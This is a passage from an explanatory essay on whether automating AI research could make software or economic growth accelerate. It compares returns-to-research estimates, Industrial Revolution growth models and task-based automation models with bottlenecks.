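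Cunningham and colleagues arrive at the same value with a short calculation. By one estimate, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so software efficiency triples. Staff numbers at leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year. Output and input grow equally fast, so β is 1. The return to research is the reciprocal of β, or more precisely λ/β, and is also 1 here.

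Other estimates of software progress lead to very different results. The table uses the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research inputs assumed to triple every year in each case. The last column gives the total for the scenario behind the six-year simulation. Growth is explosive only if this total exceeds 1.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Implied β_S | Total for the scenario |
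|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 1.2 | 1.16 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 1.32 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 0.9 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 0.5 | 2.42 |

The break-even point is an improvement of about 2.1-fold a year, or a β_S of about 1.5. Most of the estimates are above it. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, fully automated software research would accelerate strongly even if chips did not improve.

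The two lowest figures come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better methods help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this that some of what looks like software progress may have worked well only because companies kept training larger models. If the companies ran out of chips, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers might gain little from new methods.

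Chips also matter for the research itself, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, shows how much this affects estimates of the return to research. Its figures for an AI company imply that software efficiency tripled each year while research staff grew 2.3-fold and computing power 3.7-fold. If staff are the only input, the return is about 1.3, above the 1 needed for software progress to accelerate when AI replaces the staff. But if computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and does not grow, the return falls by a factor of about three, to below 1.

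Computing power does grow in the model of Davidson and colleagues, so this does not directly refute it. Suppose computing power for experiments makes up two thirds of software research effort, and better and more numerous chips speed up those experiments but better software does not. By a rough calculation, the scenario behind the simulation then falls just short of the threshold. Raising automation in the other activities from 5% to a little over 6% crosses it again. Whether growth is explosive in this scenario therefore depends on differences far too small to measure. The broader claim, that full automation of software research plus modest automation elsewhere is close to enough, holds up better, as long as chips remain fairly easy to improve.

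More data on the past may not settle the matter. Erdil and colleagues examined several kinds of software, including Stockfish, a chess program whose progress they tracked from 2013 to 2024. It improved gradually, except for a jump in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. It is hard to decide which researchers to count for such a program. One could count only the people working on the best chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first group may grow much faster than the second. Often, none of the available measures of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. That assumption is surely wrong, but if we can't reject it using the data, we can't use the same data to determine whether β is 0.8 or 1.2.

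Researchers at Forethought, where Davidson works, have been fairly optimistic about the strength of the feedback. Their *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that software feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, a Forethought essay based on mathematical work that was still in progress, puts the odds that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for chip production.

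These odds are judgements and don't match the 2026 calibration very closely. With a β_H of 0.2, fully automated chip research would exceed the threshold by a factor of five, yet the essay gives it only a 65% chance. The 80% for chip production presumably depends on production methods improving too, since building more chips with the same methods can bring the total to 1 but no higher. The even odds for software seem about right, given that estimates of β_S fall both above and below 1.

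### How strong the feedback is now

The models above mostly concern AI that does a given share of research by itself. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the feedback is now from how much researchers benefit from better AI models. They measure the AI models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

On past trends, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is a gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. To meet this condition, adopting it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

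The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider even that very likely an overestimate, and faster engineering does not speed up all of research equally, since experiments still need chips.

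A feedback of 9% per point would not make progress accelerate indefinitely, but if it stayed constant, software would improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would from growth in outside inputs alone. The feedback probably isn't constant, though. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to doing much of the coding, so the latest points may have contributed more than the early ones. The threshold is just as uncertain, since a return to research of 2 instead of 1 would halve it to about 7.5%, and AI would already be above it.

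Burtsev's model suggests that crossing the threshold would be easy to miss. Just above it, amplification is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. A company that keeps adding chips and staff can also progress rapidly without ever reaching the threshold. Measuring one company at a time could mislead too. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large at the same company and 0.5 times as large at its rival, which copies or buys the result. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

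## What accelerated growth in the Industrial Revolution

The record of AI progress, at only a few years, is too short to show whether technology can keep speeding up its own growth. The Industrial Revolution allows a longer test. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) cites figures from the economist Angus Maddison, which imply that British output per hour worked grew by only 0.03% a year between 1700 and 1780. It then grew by 0.9% a year until 1820, 1.1% until 1870 and 2.1% between 1913 and 1989.

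Economists have two main explanations for the acceleration. According to the reallocation account, technology improved at a steady pace, and growth rose because people moved from one way of producing things to another. According to the population account, technology improved faster and faster because a growing population had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. Reallocation stops raising the growth rate once everyone has moved, but population feedback could in principle have continued for as long as people kept having more children when they got richer.

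### A switch away from land

The best-known reallocation model is the one that Hansen and Prescott published in its final form in 2002. People can make the same good in two ways, on farms or in factories. With the exponents from the 1998 draft, the production functions are

farms: Y = A_farm × K^0.1 × L^0.6 × Z^0.3

factories: Y = A_factory × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here Z is land, which is in fixed supply, so each extra farm worker adds less output than the last. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows when people are better off, and in the model this keeps farmers poor. Better farming makes people richer for a while, but the population then grows on the same land until output per person falls back to where it started. If farm productivity rises by 3.2% every 35 years, population can grow by about 0.3% a year with no change in living standards.

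Factory productivity improves much faster than farm productivity, by 52% every 35 years, but at first it is too low for factories to make a profit. Wages and the cost of capital do not rise in the farming economy, so factories that get slightly better every year must eventually break even. Workers and capital then start to move to factories, and in Hansen and Prescott's simulation less than 1% of them are still in farming after three generations. Growth in output per worker accelerates during the move, then settles at about 2% a year, although neither technology is improving any faster than before.

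Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2023), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, simplify the model by leaving out capital. Once the switch begins, the share of workers still on the land, h, falls by a constant percentage each year. Growth of output per person is then

g = g_S − (g_S − g_M) × h / (1 − α + αh)

where g_M is growth before the switch, g_S is the growth rate of factory productivity, and α is now the exponent on land. When everyone farms (h = 1), growth is g_M, and when nobody does, it is g_S. The table shows the path if g_M is zero, g_S is 2% a year and α is one half.

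| Years since the switch began | Workers still on the land | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 17 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 35 | 25% | 1.2% |
| 58 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 115 | 1% | 2.0% |

This resembles the shift of spending towards faster-growing sectors, but here the two products are identical, so the slower technology loses nearly all its workers. Growth is super-exponential for a century but never exceeds 2%.

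Because h falls at a constant rate, a few decades of recent data are enough to estimate when the switch began. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke measure how quickly the share of workers in farming has fallen, using data from 1949 onwards for Britain and the United States and from 1991 onwards for other countries, then extrapolate back to the year when the share would have been 100%. This gives 1812 for Britain, 1875 for the United States, 1874 for Japan, 1965 for India and 1977 for China. They use no output data to find these dates, yet British and American growth was higher and rising after them.

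The dates are impressively plausible for such a simple method, but they can't be literally correct, because plenty of Britons worked outside farming in 1812. The method also works better for some countries than for others. It implies that about 45% of Americans worked in farming in 1900, when the true figure was 40%. For France it implies 75%, when the true figure was 41%.

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's other test is weaker than it looks. In their model, the gap between current and long-run growth should shrink at the same rate as the farming share. For Britain, the farming data imply that 97.9% of the gap remains after each year, and the output data imply 99.7%. The gap halves in 33 years at the first rate and 231 years at the second, though they call the two rates almost equal. The American figures, 96.9% and 97.7%, are closer, with halving times of 22 and 30 years.

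The larger problem is that these models take technological progress as given. Factory methods improve for centuries before anyone uses them, but the models do not include the people who improve them. In *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) acknowledge that the approach studies the consequences of technological progress without trying to explain it. When they apply the model to English data from 1245 to 1845, they set the starting level of factory productivity so that the switch to factory methods happens in 1745. The model can therefore show how growth would rise after such a switch, but it does not independently explain the date.

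### More people, more ideas

The population account tries to explain the technological progress itself. Michael Kremer gave the classic version in 1993. As in Hansen and Prescott's farming economy, better technology leads to a larger population. But in Kremer's model, a larger population also produces more ideas, so technology improves faster, which allows the population to grow faster still.

This feedback is weaker the more output depends on land. If output per person always returns to the same level, population is proportional to A^(1/α). With Hansen and Prescott's land exponent of α = 0.3, doubling technology eventually increases the population tenfold. With 0.54, a recent estimate for England, the increase is only 3.6-fold, because crowding reduces output per person more quickly.

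Here 1/α takes the place of θ in the threshold for accelerating growth, λθ > β. If λ is 1, the two land exponents give values of 3.3 and 1.9 for the left side. With the modern American β of 3.1, growth would accelerate slightly in the first case and slow down in the second. But ideas may have been much easier to find in the Bronze Age than they are now. Ben Garfinkel raises a similar problem in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he finds that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data.

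Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. If people are the source of ideas, a large isolated region should make more progress than a small one, because it starts with more people. *Understanding growth in Europe 1700 1870* (2009) summarises Kremer's finding that larger separated regions had denser populations as well as bigger ones. A larger region would hold more people even with the same technology, but if living standards are the same everywhere, higher density implies better technology.

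The comparison between isolated regions is some evidence that larger populations find more ideas, but only a few large regions were isolated for long enough, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. More importantly, the comparison cannot show that growth in any one region kept speeding up. Larger regions would have had more people looking for ideas, found more of them and become denser even if the feedback were too weak to make growth accelerate.

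In Kremer's model, growth keeps accelerating unless there is a demographic transition. Later models offer possible explanations for why one occurred. In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, the return on education rises, parents have fewer children, and the economy moves from stagnation with high fertility to sustained growth with lower fertility. Jones's 2001 model also uses population and ideas to explain the start of modern growth.

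The curve that reaches infinity by 2047 comes from David Roodman's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output going back thousands of years. The model matches the general pattern of accelerating growth but underestimates how fast growth became in the Industrial Revolution. A reply to Garfinkel's essay defends the model but says that the slow growth of recent decades is also near the edge of what it allows. The model thus predicted too little growth and then too much within two centuries, which suggests that something besides the size of the economy was affecting growth.

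### Productivity estimates from English wages

Choosing between these accounts requires knowing when technology began to improve faster. Output per person is a poor guide, because in a Malthusian economy better technology can increase the population without making people richer. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) avoids this problem by examining wages and population together in England between 1250 and 1870.

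They start from the equation

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

where W is the real wage. With land and technology fixed, wages fall as the number of workers rises. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues roughly halved the English population and wages rose a great deal. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If technology had improved in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, population and wages began to rise together, which they could do only if something else had changed.

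To measure changes in productivity, Bouscasse and colleagues need to know how strongly population affects wages. They use the Black Death because it killed people for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, they estimate that a 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. They then treat any change in wages that population cannot explain as a change in productivity.

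The wage data are for unskilled building workers. The population figures before 1540 come mainly from records of manors and villages. Data on land rents and capital are also available after 1760. The full model allows for capital accumulation and for the response of population to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity growth, in percent per decade, in three versions of the model.

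| | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last row, which implies growth of about 0.2% a year before the Industrial Revolution and a surprisingly low 0.5% during it.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the 1600 date from the data, allowing growth to start in any decade between 1550 and 1800. 1600 is the favoured date in every version of their model, though the simplest gives only a 60% chance that growth started before 1640. They chose the date of the later change, 1810, in advance. The ranges around their preferred growth estimates, 1% to 4% before 1810 and 3% to 8% after it, also overlap slightly.

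The main alternative is economic historian Gregory Clark's series, in which English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Part of the difference comes from an error in Clark's 2010 series that produced a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550, which he corrected in 2016. This also matters for the reallocation account, because Hansen and colleagues used Clark's data to argue that farm productivity peaked around the fifteenth century and then stagnated for 300 years, giving factory methods time to catch up. They consider their result robust to plausible errors, but such a long stagnation is hard to reconcile with productivity that starts rising in 1600.

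The new estimates also have weaknesses. They assume that employers paid workers what an extra worker produced, but lords in medieval England could force some people to work. Bouscasse and colleagues chose building workers partly because their work was relatively voluntary. The estimates also depend on how many days a year people worked. If the working year became much longer, as some research finds, estimated productivity growth is 3% a decade before 1800 and 6% after 1810.

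If the dates are roughly right, neither account explains the growth well on its own. Steam power cannot explain growth that began two centuries before it spread. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi, whom Bouscasse and colleagues cite, find that the share of workers in farming also began its long fall around 1600, which fits the reallocation account. But output per worker began to rise at about the same time in farming, industry and services, so the growth did not come only from workers moving to sectors that had always been more productive.

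The population account also has difficulty explaining why England's technology began to improve around 1600 and not around 1300, when its population was at least as large. Population also responded slowly to income. Doubling people's incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague the population took about 120 to 350 years to recover half its losses. Feedback this weak could have operated over thousands of years, but it could not have caused a sudden acceleration.

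This evidence is not enough to reject Kremer's theory, however. English inventors could use ideas from other countries, so productivity growth in England might have depended on the population of a much larger area. Kremer's world population data imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues cannot distinguish this rate from zero.

A change in how people produced and spread ideas may instead have accelerated growth. Bouscasse and colleagues list several possible causes, including the Reformation, growing international trade, and printing, which spread across Europe after 1450 and led to much cheaper books and higher literacy. London's population also grew from 55,000 in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Changes like these could have raised the growth rate without making it keep rising. The timing counts against the popular explanation that growth began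 with the secure property rights established after the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

### How much the escape from land explains

Estimated productivity growth after 1810 drops from 16% to 5% a decade when the model allows land to become less important. The declining importance of land accounts for over two thirds of what would otherwise look like technological progress.

Before steam power, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed much more land than coal did. Between 1700 and 1850, energy use in England and Wales rose elevenfold, and coal's share of it rose from half to 92%. Bouscasse and colleagues use rents to infer how much this reduced the importance of land. After 1760 the amounts of labour and capital rose rapidly, which should have made land scarce and expensive, but rents rose only modestly. To match this, the exponent on land in their production function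 has to fall from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860.

It is tempting to conclude that replacing land with coal would have caused the take-off even if productivity had not grown at all. The model does not support this. In the long run, wages in the model tend towards a level given by

w = μ / (αγ) + constant

where w is the logarithm of the wage, μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the exponent on land, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. A smaller α raises wages only if μ is above zero. The table shows the wage that the economy would eventually reach, relative to its level without productivity growth. It uses the version of the model with a changing working year, in which α falls from 0.49 to 0.22.

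| Productivity growth per decade | Land as important as before 1760 | Land as important as in 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 3% | 2 | about 4 |
| 6% | 4 | 19 |

Without productivity growth, reducing the economy's dependence on land has no lasting effect on wages, because the population eventually grows until people are as poor as before. If productivity grows by 6% a decade, the same change makes long-run wages nearly five times as high.

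The same conclusion holds over periods shorter than the centuries population took to adjust. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, or about 10% a decade. To keep output per person from falling, productivity had to grow at roughly this rate times the land exponent α, assuming that capital grew in line with output. The required growth was 5.4% a decade with the old exponent of 0.54 and 2.9% with the new one of 0.29. At the estimated productivity growth of 5% a decade, living standards would have stagnated with the old exponent and risen with the new one. If productivity had kept growing at its pre-1800 rate of 2% a decade, output per person would have fallen with either exponent.

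The shift away from land explains much of the acceleration in total output, but people became richer only because productivity was growing as well. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the high growth of the Industrial Revolution "only partly" to productivity, but they do not claim that productivity growth was unimportant.

The same model also explains why wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while technology was improving. In the model, rapid population growth is enough to hold wages down as long as land remains important. Friedrich Engels instead blamed capitalists for taking the gains. Economists who judged technological progress by living standards would have missed most of it.

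### One long acceleration or one slow step

English records begin in the thirteenth century, but the claim that growth has always accelerated depends on much older data. Garfinkel examines these data and finds "very little empirical support" for the view that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century.

Garfinkel's main objection is that many of the numbers are little more than guesses. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. If someone making such estimates already had a theory of how population grew, fitting a curve to them may only recover that theory. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not used before. The more reliable ones were, if anything, weakly at odds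 with hyperbolic growth. He also suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation.

Small errors matter a great deal when growth is this slow. The reply to Garfinkel's essay points out that growth between the years 1 and 1500 looks faster than before, but that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would undermine this. Over 1,500 years, such an error changes the estimated annual growth rate by 0.027 percentage points, which is comparable to the growth rate itself, probably only a few hundredths of a percent.

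Garfinkel suggests that the growth rate may instead have risen once, from one fairly steady level to another, over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks this account fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration, which he does not claim to have ruled out.

The reply concedes most of the criticism of the early data but argues that if the data are worthless, they count against neither theory, and one should prefer whichever is simpler and fits the reliable period better. Continuous acceleration needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate growth rates with sudden jumps between them. Growth has also risen fairly continuously since 1500, the period with better data, and a model with one abrupt jump fits this badly.

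This is a good argument against an abrupt jump, but less so against a slow step. The transition in Hansen and Prescott's model takes about a century, and growth rises throughout. The estimates for England, where productivity growth goes from zero to 2% and then 5% a decade over more than 200 years, could be part of either a slow step or a much longer acceleration. Clear evidence on whether growth had already been accelerating for thousands of years before 1500 would distinguish the two. The reply's author considers Chinese population figures the only early series likely to be informative by itself, and thinks a noisy hyperbolic model would fit them. Garfinkel is unconvinced. For now, the early data seem too poor to settle the matter.

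The two patterns could also have the same cause on different scales. If a small group of people grows much faster than everyone else, it has little effect on world growth until it becomes a large part of the world. Total growth can then seem to jump even if each technology has progressed smoothly. In the reply's example, the beginning of farming, the amount of food people could find stayed roughly constant while the amount they could grow kept increasing. Once most food came from farms, total food production grew faster, even if farming had been improving steadily all along.

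### What would make growth accelerate again

On the reallocation account, growth will not speed up again merely because it has done so before. An economy can gain from moving away from land only once, and little of that gain remains. According to Hansen and Prescott, the value of American farmland fell from 88% of annual output in 1870 to 9% in 1990. A further acceleration would need a new method of production that improves faster than existing ones or avoids a bottleneck that now limits them. Machines that can do all human work would be an obvious candidate, since labour limits growth today much as land did before 1760. Growth would rise while machines replaced workers and then settle at a new rate.

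That could happen much faster than in the nineteenth century. The reply to Garfinkel gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. When the sector makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. The reply still expresses doubt that this would produce a very sudden take-off, partly because the automated sector would depend on the rest of the economy.

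The population account gives more reason to expect growth that keeps accelerating. If feedback between people and ideas drove growth until richer people stopped having more children, AI systems that do research could restore that feedback, because a richer economy can build more of them. Their number would also respond to growth much faster than the English population did. But the feedback would have to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and the historical evidence that it ever did so is weaker than the smooth curves make it look.

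If the Industrial Revolution was a single slow step up in growth, there is no past trend of acceleration to extrapolate. Garfinkel concludes that there is therefore less reason to expect an explosion in growth. The lack of a trend removes one argument for an AI take-off but does not weaken the others. On this view, someone looking at world output in 1600 would also have had no trend from which to predict the growth of the nineteenth century.

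The English estimates also show how hard it is to separate reallocation from technological progress. The steam engine was an invention, but it raised growth largely by letting people replace land with coal. In a model with fixed exponents, nearly all of this counts as productivity growth, at 16% a decade. If land's exponent can fall, productivity growth is only 5%, and the rest is treated as structural change. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants. Inventing machines that could do all work would create the same ambiguity, since an economist could attribute the resulting growth to the invention or to the investment and reallocation that followed.

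If technology stopped improving once workers had begun moving from farms to factories, output per person in Hansen and Prescott's model would stop growing soon after the last workers left farming, because factories still need workers. Full automation would remove that limit, so output could keep growing even with fixed technology.

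## Why acceleration driven by technology can also be temporary

New technology can make growth accelerate temporarily. The acceleration may end because firms finish adopting an invention, because work that machines still can't do holds back the rest of the economy, or because researchers use up the easy improvements. Forecasters of AI's effect on growth differ largely in how soon they expect such limits to matter.

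### A single batch of automation

In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, suppose that machines do a share f of the tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output is then given by

1/Y = f²/K + (1−f)²/L

where K and L are the amounts of work that all machines and all people can do in a year. Each automated task gets K/f of machine work, and each remaining task gets L/(1−f) of human work. Raising f moves work from people to machines, which are cheaper, and lets the workforce concentrate on fewer tasks.

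In a hypothetical economy, machines do half the tasks and earn a third of all income. People invest 20% of output, 5% of the machines wear out each year, and output grows by 2% a year because workers gradually get better at their tasks. AI then automates another tenth of all tasks over ten years. Growth averages 3.2% during those years, drops to 2.3% as soon as the automation is complete, and is down to 2.1% twenty years later. Output ends up 22% above its old path, so the automation permanently raises the level of output but not its growth rate.

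Faster growth lasts only if automation continues. If machines take over a fixed percentage x of the remaining human tasks each year, output per worker eventually grows at

g = x / (1 − σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2%, and automating 3% produces growth of 6%. Even this continuing stream makes growth faster without making it accelerate. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to take over a larger percentage of the remaining tasks every year.

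The task model helps to explain why American growth stayed near 2% through a century of automation. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note that the model reconciles increasing automation with steady growth, but that very rapid automation could still cause a large, if temporary, surge in output. For example, if automation raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33% a year, which counts as explosive.

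### How bottlenecks limit the gain

The more production relies on tasks that machines can't do, the smaller such a surge will be. Suppose output requires two tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and people currently do 100 units of each, which yields 100 units of output. If machines double the amount of the first task, output rises to 133. If they multiply it by ten, output rises to 182. Even if the first task becomes unlimited, output only reaches 200, because there are still only 100 units of the second task.

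Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for this limit. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows this factor for different tasks and elasticities.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
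| Half of all labour, a third of costs | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all costs | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If the elasticity between tasks were 1 or more, making even one task free would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that it can't be higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, for which a survey of earlier studies finds an average of 0.3 and some recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. They also point to the share of American business income that goes to computers, which should fall as computing power grows if the elasticity is below 1. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power has increased enormously.

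The formula probably understates the gain, because it assumes that nobody does more of the other tasks. In the two-task example, the people who used to do the first task could move to the second, which would double the second task to 200 units and raise output to 400. If AI did half of all human work for free and σ was 0.3, output would rise by 48% instead of 19% if the displaced workers were fully productive in other jobs. Retraining takes time, so the immediate gain would be between the two.

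However, moving workers does not remove the limit. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which 5% of tasks always need people, and suggest running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through the night as examples. Growth in this economy eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Research could have similar bottlenecks. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but as Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

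### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past American growth depended on automating new tasks. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each task was over the decades. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

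TFP in American business grew by 1.2% a year over this period. Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. About 35% of income went to machines, so their faster improvement contributed about 1.3 points a year, enough to account for all of the TFP growth.

In their model, firms switch a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so automation raises productivity only afterwards, as the machines keep improving. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same rate, TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement would hardly have mattered.

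This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated tasks. If firms automated at half that pace, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The loss from freezing automation also depends on the chosen elasticity. It is 57% of TFP growth when σ is 0.1 and more than 100% when σ is 0.5. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February 2026, attributes only "around half" of past growth to automation. The broad conclusion that growth needed continuing automation is plausible, but the 87% is a rough estimate.

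### How fast growth could accelerate

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Better ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They simulate one future in which machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, and another in which all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | As in business generally | As in the computer industry |
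|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do everything | explosion more than 75 years away | infinite output before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

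In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, an economy where machines will eventually do every task and growth will explode looks the same as one where some tasks will always need people and growth will eventually fall below today's rate. The faster scenario starts with growth at 4.2%, roughly twice the long-run American rate, so its dates may be too early.

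Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which the share of tasks people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. They measure the strength of the feedback between research and automation with a number Φ. If Φ is 1 or more, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. In the slower future Φ is 0.95, so growth rises very gradually to 19%. It would settle at 9% if Φ was 0.90 and at 32% if Φ was 0.97. By their approximate formula, Φ reaches 1 when machines take over about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, and ChatGPT's answers put the historical rate at 1.7%. The data therefore can't tell us whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration. The prediction that acceleration will be slow is sturdier, as long as automation continues at about its historical pace.

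Critics who expect faster growth mostly reject that last assumption. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. In the version of their work he discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, compared with nearly 10% in the March 2026 draft. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists see bottlenecks as serious constraints. Bottlenecks can't explain the whole difference, though, since the two simulated futures have the same elasticity between tasks and differ in how fast machines improve.

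### When the easy improvements run out

Acceleration could also end because research gets harder. The usual models keep β, the difficulty of research, constant, but β could rise as researchers use up the easier ideas. Suppose AI does all the research on its own software, so that progress accelerates while β is below 1. Software efficiency initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, and β starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.1 with every tenfold improvement in efficiency.

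| Year | Efficiency relative to start | β | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 1.7 | 10 | 0.8 | 178% |
| 3.6 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 282% |
| 7.3 | 1 million | 1.3 | 100% |
| 19.6 | 100 million | 1.5 | 16% |

If β had stayed at 0.7, efficiency would have become infinite after 3.3 years. With a rising β, progress nearly triples in speed, then slows down and eventually almost stops. The two paths are similar for the first year or two, so early data would not show which one AI was on. The temporary acceleration still makes software a million times more efficient before progress returns to its original speed.

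Physical limits could end the acceleration more abruptly. A program needs some minimum number of operations to do its job, and no researcher can reduce that number. If today's AI software used a thousand times the minimum and its efficiency tripled every year, it would reach the limit in just over six years. Nobody knows how far today's software is from the minimum for the tasks that matter. Chips could keep improving after software reached its limit, but they have physical limits too.

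The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) predicts that the returns to research will fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. It cites the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that technology tends to improve by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If total factor productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. In 130 years of American data, Philippon finds only one change in the size of the annual increase, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity.

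According to the post, AI will make the steps larger, which would cause a dramatic but temporary acceleration, and growth will settle at a higher rate than before. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because the percentage growth rate keeps falling if the steps stay equal in size.

The post is partly a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, who calculate that growth would keep accelerating after full automation even with fairly strong diminishing returns to capital. They assume that a 1% increase in research effort always raises TFP by about 0.32% in the long run. If that figure fell to zero, technology could no longer keep growth accelerating, though a fully automated economy could still grow fast.

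According to the post, probably nobody would buy so much output, and the result would resemble China's empty "ghost cities", which were built without enough people to live in them. A rich economy could invest in the wrong things, but unwanted buildings are different from factories that companies use to build more factories.

### Automation that outruns the bottlenecks

In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth can accelerate despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The task model with an elasticity of 0.5 shows why speed matters. AI's share of the cost of research, which measures how much extra AI labour helps, is s in

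s / (1 − s) = (f / (1 − f))² × L / K

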